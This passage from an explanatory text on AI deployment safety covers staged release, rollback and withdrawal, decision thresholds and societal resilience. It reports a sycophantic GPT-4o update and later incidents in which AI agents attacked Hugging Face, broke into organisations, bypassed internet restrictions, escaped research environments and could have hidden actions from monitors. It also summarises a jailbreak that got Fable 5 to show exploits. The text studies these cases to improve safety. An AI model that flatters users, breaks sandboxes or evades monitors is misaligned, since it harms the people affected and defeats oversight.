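Other failures are spread so thinly that no single session looks like a failure. Suppose a hiring tool selects 10% of the applicants from one group and 9% of equally good applicants from another. Each rejection looks ordinary. The company would have to think of comparing the groups, and it would need roughly 7,000 applicants from each to distinguish the gap clearly from chance.

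Finally, some problems appear only at full scale. During a Cloudflare outage, many customers couldn't log in to the company's dashboard. Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that after engineers fixed the original fault, the backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard and made it unreliable for another 50 minutes. A test on 1% of customers would have produced only about 1% of the backlog. AI agents could cause similar trouble if, for example, thousands of copies sold the same shares at the same moment.

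### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI brought staged release into the debate about AI with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It declined to publish the full model because it feared malicious uses, and released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, and that OpenAI began to call it a "staged release" in May.

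OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses were meant to leave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside research organisations studied the larger models. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a finding from one of these partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest one.

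Neither did. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it listed five findings:

- People found the model's text convincing. They gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one before that.
- Extremists could adapt it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies.
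- Its text was hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of it, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".
- Researchers needed common standards for studying bias.

Only the finding about misuse depended on watching what the public did with the model. The other four findings could have come from sharing the model with only a few partners. The pauses clearly gave the partners time to work, but GPT-2 provides much less evidence that a developer can learn about misuse by releasing a model and watching how people use it. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of all threats.

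GPT-2's release also differed from a canary release because OpenAI limited the size of the model instead of the number of users. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. Each stage tested a different model from the next, so a clean record for the 774-million-parameter version would be little evidence that the largest was safe if the danger came from an ability that only the largest had. The largest model's text was only slightly more credible, which reasonably made OpenAI more willing to release it, but credibility is only one of the things that make a model useful to a propagandist.

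A developer can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research on how a system affects society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so a 12-day stage leaves little time for it.

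### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had run nearly every kind of check that this section describes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the results:

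- Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before anyone uses it, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

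OpenAI launched the update because it scored well and the users approved of it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

People tend to like flattery, so a test of which version users prefer will favour the more flattering one. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users approved of the update. Training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it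 had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A slower release would have helped only if somebody had read the conversations or listened to the complaints, instead of just counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so a canary release to 1% of them would have reached 5 million people. Their complaints might well have revealed the problem while sparing the other 495 million. But the users in the A/B test were already a kind of canary, and OpenAI took their reaction as a reason to launch.

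Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. This is fair, although easier to say in hindsight. Testers who spend hours with a new model will often dislike something about it, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. A less disruptive rule would be to respond to such doubts by looking for a missing measurement. A few staff could have spent a day asking both versions of the model for advice on bad business ideas and comparing the answers.

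OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good, and to measure sycophancy before each launch. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. This extra stage is useful, but the volunteers may not be the people most easily harmed by a flattering chatbot.

### Cloudflare's outages and its "Fail Small" plan

Cloudflare had two large outages in late 2025, both started by changes that skipped the staged process it already used to release software.

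The first began on 18 November with a file that helps Cloudflare tell human visitors from bots. Prince explains that a program rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network. After engineers changed the permissions on a database, the program began listing many entries twice. The file grew past a fixed limit of 200 entries, which crashed the software that read it, and websites across the network showed error pages. Most traffic didn't recover until 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, although Cloudflare later said the significant failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

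Engineers were making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The program produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that they had already updated. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which led staff to suspect an attack. Releasing one component in stages doesn't limit the damage if its output goes everywhere immediately.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December it was gradually rolling out protection against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, when staff noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic stopped working for 25 minutes. This second change took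 one minute to spread, and automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes later. That was fast by most standards, but the damage had already reached its full extent.

Cloudflare responded with a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which extends gradual release to changes in configuration, the settings and data that control how software behaves. It also asked its teams to stop a failure in one product from spreading to others. For example, if the bot detector receives a bad file, it should keep using the last good one or let visitors through, instead of taking the website down.

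The plan soon caused an outage. On 20 February 2026 a new automatic task, which Cloudflare had written to replace a risky manual one, began deleting customers' blocks of internet addresses by mistake. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have removed all of them in a little over three hours. The test data had not been realistic enough to reveal the bug, and no automatic check was in place to stop the deletions. But because the task worked through the blocks one after another, about three quarters of them were still in place when the engineer stepped in. Full recovery took another four hours and 17 minutes.

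By spring 2026 Cloudflare had finished the plan. The company says that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected and reversed it. This seems likely for a fault that crashes software immediately, since it would show up in the first few requests. The company's measurements would be much less useful for detecting a change that let more bots through without causing crashes.

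Gradual release also gives attackers more time before a fix reaches everyone. Both outages in 2025 came from systems that Cloudflare had designed to deliver changes quickly to stay ahead of attackers. The security company CrowdStrike accepted a similar trade-off before its much larger outage in 2024. A developer who wants to block a new jailbreak faces the same choice. If an attack succeeds 50 times a day, testing the fix for six hours before using it allows about 12 more successes. That is usually better than risking breaking the service for everyone, but not if each success could do grave harm.

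### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI practises iterative deployment, releasing successive systems partly to learn from their use and correct the next ones, which goes further than using stages to check a finished product. Its account of the GPT-4o update gave the reasons: "Our evals won't catch everything", and "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that gradual releases also give people and institutions time to adapt.

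This is Wildavsky's trial and error applied to AI, and it rightly assumes that developers can foresee little. OpenAI says that a year before the flattering update, it hadn't seen as many people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Laboratory tests could not have measured a habit users had not yet formed. The update itself is weaker evidence than it appears, because the expert testers had noticed something wrong before the launch.

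One objection to releasing in stages is that users may not have agreed to take part. Doctors must explain the risks of a drug trial to patients, who can refuse to join, but ChatGPT's users had no such choice about the April 2025 update. OpenAI didn't actively announce the update, because it expected the changes to be subtle, so people who noticed that their chatbot had become more agreeable had no easy way to find out why. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

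A supporter of iterative deployment can reply that makers learn from every product after selling it, and that car buyers aren't asked for formal consent to this. This is a good reply for small, reversible harms to people who chose the product, but a much weaker one for harms to people who didn't. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test of its agents, which wasn't even a release. Cloudflare's practice of starting with free customers raises a milder form of the same question, since it exposes them to more risk than paying customers. However, they get the service for free, and Cloudflare could tell them about the arrangement.

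Another objection is that competition gives companies a reason to shorten each stage. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in 2023 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". In the earlier example, cutting the canary from 30 days to three lets the company release its product 27 days sooner, but it reduces the chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault from 95% to 26%, and users bear most of the extra risk.

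GPT-2 offers mixed evidence. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, which limited what its own delay could achieve. But Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. When others released larger models that autumn, OpenAI kept to its plan. Far less money was at stake in 2019, though, so this is weak evidence of how long a company would hold back a profitable model today.

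Competition makes a developer's decision to release poor evidence that the release is safe enough to learn from, though it doesn't refute the argument for learning from use. Outsiders can ask for better evidence, such as the stopping conditions the developer wrote down before the trial and examples of releases it has stopped. Even with that evidence, learning from use works only if people can recover from the first failures.

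### How earlier releases train later models

In iterative deployment, developers assume they will learn something about the next system from each round. But a release can also unintentionally change the next system, because people publish some of what a chatbot writes and developers later train new models on text collected from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this loop can act like reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

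The proof concerns REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes each of a model's answers more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and users publish the 200 they like and discard the rest. If each published answer gets a reward of 1 and each discarded one gets 0, the 800 discarded answers have no effect on the update. REINFORCE then only makes the 200 published answers more likely, and ordinary training on those answers pushes the model in exactly the same direction. The users' choices therefore act as a reward in ordinary training too, even though nobody wrote one down.

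Corrêa and colleagues tested the loop on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. In one domain, Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program stood in for the users and kept only correct solutions, preferring the shortest. The team trained the model on these solutions, gave it the puzzles again and repeated the process.

After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as at the start in two domains and about five times as many in the third. In Blocksworld, the number rose from 52 to 154. When the researchers also kept wrong solutions, it reached only 79, despite more than ten times as much training data, so most of the gain came from selecting which solutions to train on. Part of the gain may be memorization, because the model was trained and tested on the same puzzles, but later versions also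 found much longer solutions than the original model had.

Real users are less reliable judges than a program that checks puzzles, because they may publish answers that are funny, flattering or wrong in a way that suits them. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward could work against a model's safety training, and that bias in what users select could build up from one generation to the next. GPT-4o is an example of how this might happen, since OpenAI deliberately used user ratings as a reward and got a more sycophantic model. The experiment doesn't show how strong the hidden effect is in large commercial models, which learn from many other sources and get much more training afterwards.

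Even a weak effect complicates the statistics of staged release, because the 3/n bound applies only to the version that users tried. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. Three million sessions without a failure on one version are good evidence about the next only if the two behave alike, and training on the answers users prefer can make them behave differently. A developer can rerun every known failure on each new version, as OpenAI now intends to do for sycophancy, but it has to run a new canary release to find new kinds of failure.

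## Restricting, rolling back or withdrawing a system

A canary release that reveals a fault does little good unless the developer can take the faulty version away from its users. A step-back mechanism is any prepared way to restrict, roll back, suspend or withdraw a system. Rolling back means returning to an earlier version that worked. These mechanisms shorten the time to contain a failure, but they also cause problems for everyone who relies on the system, so a developer has to prepare for those effects as well as for the failure.

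### Five kinds of deployment correction

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after its release. They divide the measures into five kinds, each of which has an obvious weakness:

| Kind | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones | A blocked attacker can open another account |
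| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | One dangerous answer may be enough |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, stop customers from training it further | Harmless work suffers too |
| Limits on use cases | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
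| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it, or keep it offline until independent reviewers approve its return | Everyone loses the service |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Customers can then run agents for much longer, and some use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

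Frequency limits suit harms that grow with volume, such as a flood of fake news stories. They do little to stop a single answer that explains how to make a dangerous virus, so an output filter is a better choice in that case.

Companies have fully shut down AI systems before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once thousands of applications use it.

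### What has to exist beforehand

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four phases, which they adapt from NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents:

1. Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, chooses its responses and assigns responsibilities.
2. Monitoring and analysis: staff look for signs of trouble and work out which ones are real.
3. Execution: they apply the correction, tell the authorities and customers, and switch critical users to a fallback.
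4. Recovery and follow-up: they repair the model, test the repair, decide whether to restore service and look for the root cause.

OpenAI went through most of this cycle with an internal model that works on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that staff had observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. This was relatively easy because only a limited group inside the company was using the model.

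With a public model, a quick response depends on having five things ready:

- Control of access. The developer must be able to cut the model off everywhere it runs. If a partner company holds its own copy, the contract should oblige the partner to cut off access too.
- A preserved working version. Staff should keep an earlier version and check that it still runs with current software. It may share the fault, so they also need a plan for withdrawing both.
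- Agreed triggers. One of O'Brien and colleagues' examples is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen.
- Someone with authority to act. In another of their hypothetical cases, a model begins to misbehave at one in the morning, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep.
- A fallback for dependent users. This could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

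Companies differ in how widely they share the authority to stop a system. Toyota let any production-line worker pull a cord to pause the line. Software can also trigger a stop automatically, which is sometimes the only way to act fast enough. In 2012, a fault in its trading software cost the financial firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses where the developer can define the danger clearly, and human judgment for cases that nobody predicted.

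As a customer, the furniture shop has to plan for its supplier withdrawing the model behind the refund agent, which could happen at any time. The agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and saves $10 on each, so two weeks without it would cost the shop about $5,000 in extra work. The shop can manage this if its staff still know how to process refunds. If it dismissed them all when it bought the agent, even a short outage could leave refund requests unanswered.

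### Why repair time matters

Engineers measure how dependable a service is by its availability, the share of time during which it works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose a service runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, availability rises to 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%. If they instead make repairs ten times faster, availability rises by exactly the same amount, to 1,000/1,001.

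In 2002 Patterson, Brown and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley used this formula in *Recovery Oriented Computing* to argue that computer scientists were paying too little attention to repair. They treated hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". Their data on internet sites showed that operators' mistakes, which better hardware does not prevent, were the leading cause of outages.

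In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, Fox adds that people can check claims about repair time. Disk makers at the time quoted an average of 120 years between failures, which only a customer with a huge number of disks could verify. Repairs usually took hours or at most days, so anyone could time them. Similarly, an AI developer may need millions of sessions to put a useful bound on the rate of a rare failure, but it can practise a rollback and time it in an afternoon.

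Fox also compares two patterns of failure that result in similar availability. In April 2002 the auction site eBay had a single 280-minute outage. Six-minute outages every week would add up to about the same downtime over a year, but each would inconvenience far fewer people and probably wouldn't make the news.

His group worked on ways to make recovery quicker and less drastic. They divided the software of a satellite ground station into parts that could restart separately, which made recovery three to four times faster. They were also building an undo function for email server operators, so that they could reverse a mistake without losing data. A developer can apply the first idea to an AI agent by switching off its refund tool while leaving it able to answer questions.

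The project's web page, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, notes that 99.999% availability allows only about five minutes of downtime a year, which is too little if a person has to take part in every decision.

The formula measures only whether a service is running. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice all day counts as fully available, and taking it offline lowers its availability. Two services with equal availability can also do very different amounts of harm. Over 100,000 hours, the service with faster repairs fails about 100 times, and the one with rarer failures fails about ten times. If each failure immediately does $20,000 of irreversible damage, the first service causes about $2 million in damage and the second about $200,000.

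### When to act on a warning

Someone who receives a warning rarely knows whether it is real. Stopping is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to avoid is greater than its cost:

step back if q × H > C

Here q is the chance that the warning is real, H is the harm that stopping would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of stopping. If H is $100 million and C is $2 million, the developer should stop whenever q is above 2%. At 2%, 49 of every 50 stops turn out to be unnecessary. The developer breaks even, because those 50 stops cost $100 million and avoid $100 million of harm. Staff who see 49 false alarms may well conclude that the rule is broken, even though it is working as intended.

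H covers only the harm that stopping would avoid. If the damage has already happened, or if attackers can do the same thing with another company's model, H may be small even when the failure looks alarming.

Weaker evidence can justify a milder correction. Suppose limiting how often people can use the model costs $100,000 and would avoid $60 million of the $100 million in harm. This is worth doing whenever q is above about 0.17%. Full shutdown avoids another $40 million of harm but costs another $1.9 million, so it is the better choice only when q is above 4.75%. The developer could therefore limit use at the first plausible warning and shut the model down if the evidence gets stronger.

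Fallbacks also lower the threshold for stopping. If a tested fallback cuts the cost of stopping from $2 million to $1 million, the developer should stop at 1% instead of 2%. Without a fallback, that cost may have to include injuries to people who depend on the system, such as hospital patients.

The threshold is higher for a company that ignores other people's losses. If the company would suffer only a tenth of the $100 million, its threshold is 20%. O'Brien and colleagues also expect a cautious company to lose customers to less cautious ones. They suggest that developers write the right to restrict a model into contracts and make exceptions to promises about availability, so that they are under less pressure to bring a dangerous model back. These changes reduce C for the company, but making it count the rest of H probably requires legal liability or regulation.

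### CrowdStrike's quick reversal

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. According to the company's own review, it released the file at 04:09 UTC and reversed the change at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that connected after that were not affected. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines.

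The reversal did not fix most of the machines, because they crashed whenever they started, often before they could download the correction. Somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If every machine had needed 15 minutes, the repairs would have taken more than 2 million hours. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in the meantime.

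CrowdStrike controlled its updates and had an earlier version of the file and staff who could act quickly. But its rollback depended on the same machines that had failed. Anyone who designs a stop mechanism should make sure it still works after the system it controls has failed.

Developers who run models on their own servers have an easier job, because users don't have to repair anything. When OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update, users got the old version the next time they opened ChatGPT. But rolling back an AI agent doesn't undo what it has already done, just as withdrawing a faulty update doesn't repair the computers it crashed. If the furniture shop returns to last week's version of its agent, it won't get back the addresses that this week's version sent to strangers.

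### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT at the same time. The removal was a product change rather than a response to a failure. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had become attached to its warm manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later called the sudden removal a mistake.

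OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users were choosing the model on a given day. Even if ChatGPT had just 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people.

In August 2025, GPT-4o's users had a fallback that OpenAI considered a better model, but they didn't accept it as a replacement because they valued GPT-4o's style. A developer planning a fallback therefore has to find out what people use the old system for, which benchmark scores don't measure.

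OpenAI's quick reversal is only weak evidence that it would also give in to users after an unpopular safety withdrawal, because it had given no safety reason for keeping GPT-4o unavailable. If the model had posed a serious danger, OpenAI would have faced the same anger but could not easily have brought the model back. Advance notice makes a planned retirement easier for users, but in an emergency there may be no time to give any.

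### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and cited national security without giving specific details.

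The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Limits on who can use a system are supposed to be milder than a shutdown, but a developer can't impose them unless it knows who its users are.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension could prevent little harm, because an attacker could have switched to any of the eight. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this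 conclusion, though, and the government did not give its reasons in the order.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users had a fallback. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, a notice to developers who use AI models through Vercel, pointed them to those models. It also warned that Vercel did not know if or when Fable 5 would return. A company whose product relies on a suspended model has to decide, without knowing whether the model will return, whether to wait or spend money rebuilding the product around another one.

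Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the US Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, while Mythos 5 returned first to selected US organisations. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic doesn't say how many, so readers can't tell how much the fix affects users.

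The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can people find it?

The first two questions help estimate H, and the other two help estimate how soon and how often attackers will use the jailbreak. Scores like these would make it easier to agree on a threshold in advance. They would work better if someone other than the model's developer assigned them.

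### The training pauses of 2026

Developers can also pause training or tests before release. Customers don't lose a service they already have, so the developer bears most of the burden.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says staff then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a pause in "some aspects" of training, so other work continued.

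A second trigger followed on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and that its own safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until safeguards were in place. This is a good example of an agreed trigger, because OpenAI had to act once it couldn't rule out the danger, without first having to prove it.

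On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety research to those systems first. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until smaller runs gave more evidence about how the model would behave. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so the company will keep paying for these changes.

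Anthropic also paused some of its training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

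OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for clearing an alert applied, staff took about five times as long as allowed.

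OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Before this work could resume, it required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to test the system's security further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

The tests exposed more problems, as teams of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's research environments through previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October.

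The September agent got out about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the conditions for resuming in August were probably too weak. A company that wants to resume training is not the best judge of whether it is ready. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a separate review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

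### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The US government suspended Fable 5 with export controls, which weren't designed for recalling products. The EU's AI Act includes powers that were. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also takes the product back from people who already have it.

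Before making such a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets national authorities act against individual AI systems that are dangerous and break the rules. They can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, usually within no more than 15 working days, and can ban it themselves if the operator does nothing.

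This process gives a company more opportunity to answer the evidence than Anthropic had in June. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But the process is slow, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be over long before 15 working days had passed. In a fast-moving incident, the developer will usually have to act before any regulator does.

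### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of these powers work best when the model runs on computers that its developer controls. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework because the restrictions it proposes are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

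Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer discovers a serious danger. The developer can remove the download page and ask everyone to delete their copies. Even if 99% agree, 1,000 copies remain, and any of them can be copied again. The people who refuse are also more likely to want the model for something harmful. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has to install it. Users can also remove safeguards, including any expiry date or remote switch. A stolen or leaked model is just as hard to recall.

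Some control remains over large-scale use, because running a big model for many users takes a lot of computing power, most of which belongs to cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help identify and shut down harmful deployments. That might stop someone from running 10,000 agents at once, but it would do little to stop one person from running a model on a suitable computer at home.

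The permanence of open weights also has advantages. Nobody could have suspended the open-weight model that Hugging Face's staff used to analyse the July attack. A company that builds on such a model doesn't have to worry about losing access to it, as happened to Fable 5's customers one Friday afternoon.

The EU can still order a provider to stop offering an open-weight model, and can act against businesses that keep using it in their products. It can't delete the copies on private computers or reach those outside Europe. The developer's last chance to step back is therefore before it publishes the weights, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

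## Giving society time and means to absorb harm

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so other people have to limit the harm. Banks can question odd payments, hospitals can practise working without computers, and health agencies can stockpile masks. Such measures contribute to societal resilience, the ability of institutions and people outside the AI system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms. Resilience takes time to build, but new AI capabilities now spread from the leading companies' models to freely downloadable ones within months.

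### From a capability to its impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability (development), people get access to it (diffusion), and somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). A first harmful event follows (initial harm), which then has wider consequences (impact).

Safety training, filters and staged release act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those two as given and acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy. One of Bernardi and colleagues' examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people:

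| Step | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff contact details hard to find, and punish offenders visibly enough to deter others |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal reaches secret designs | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let very few people open the designs, each with a colleague's approval |
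| Impact | A foreign state buys the designs and copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: keep false documents among the real ones, and give engineers with unwritten know-how reasons not to work for that state |

The company has to plant the false documents before the theft, so even a remedy takes preparation.

The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply, because each lowers a different term in the formula for expected harm. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts (N), defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and remedy lowers the loss from each success (L). If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's arms manufacturers, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Halving all three numbers reduces it to $12.5 million. The real gain may be smaller, because the criminals who give up first are probably the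 least skilled, which would raise the average success rate of those who remain.

Most of these measures also work against criminals who don't use AI, so a company that adopts them gets some benefit even if the AI threat turns out to be exaggerated.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and evaluate them.
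3. Put the chosen responses into practice and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step.

They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep going through this cycle. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares it to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Adaptation can work, then, but cars had been on the roads for more than half a century before deaths began to fall. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that measures against smoking took decades to arrive after people widely understood its dangers.

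### What the evidence says about resilience measures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts resilience measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to it. A company can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It can absorb an attack by isolating infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running, and recover by restoring data from offline copies. Governments can help companies adapt by collecting incident reports and rewarding better security.

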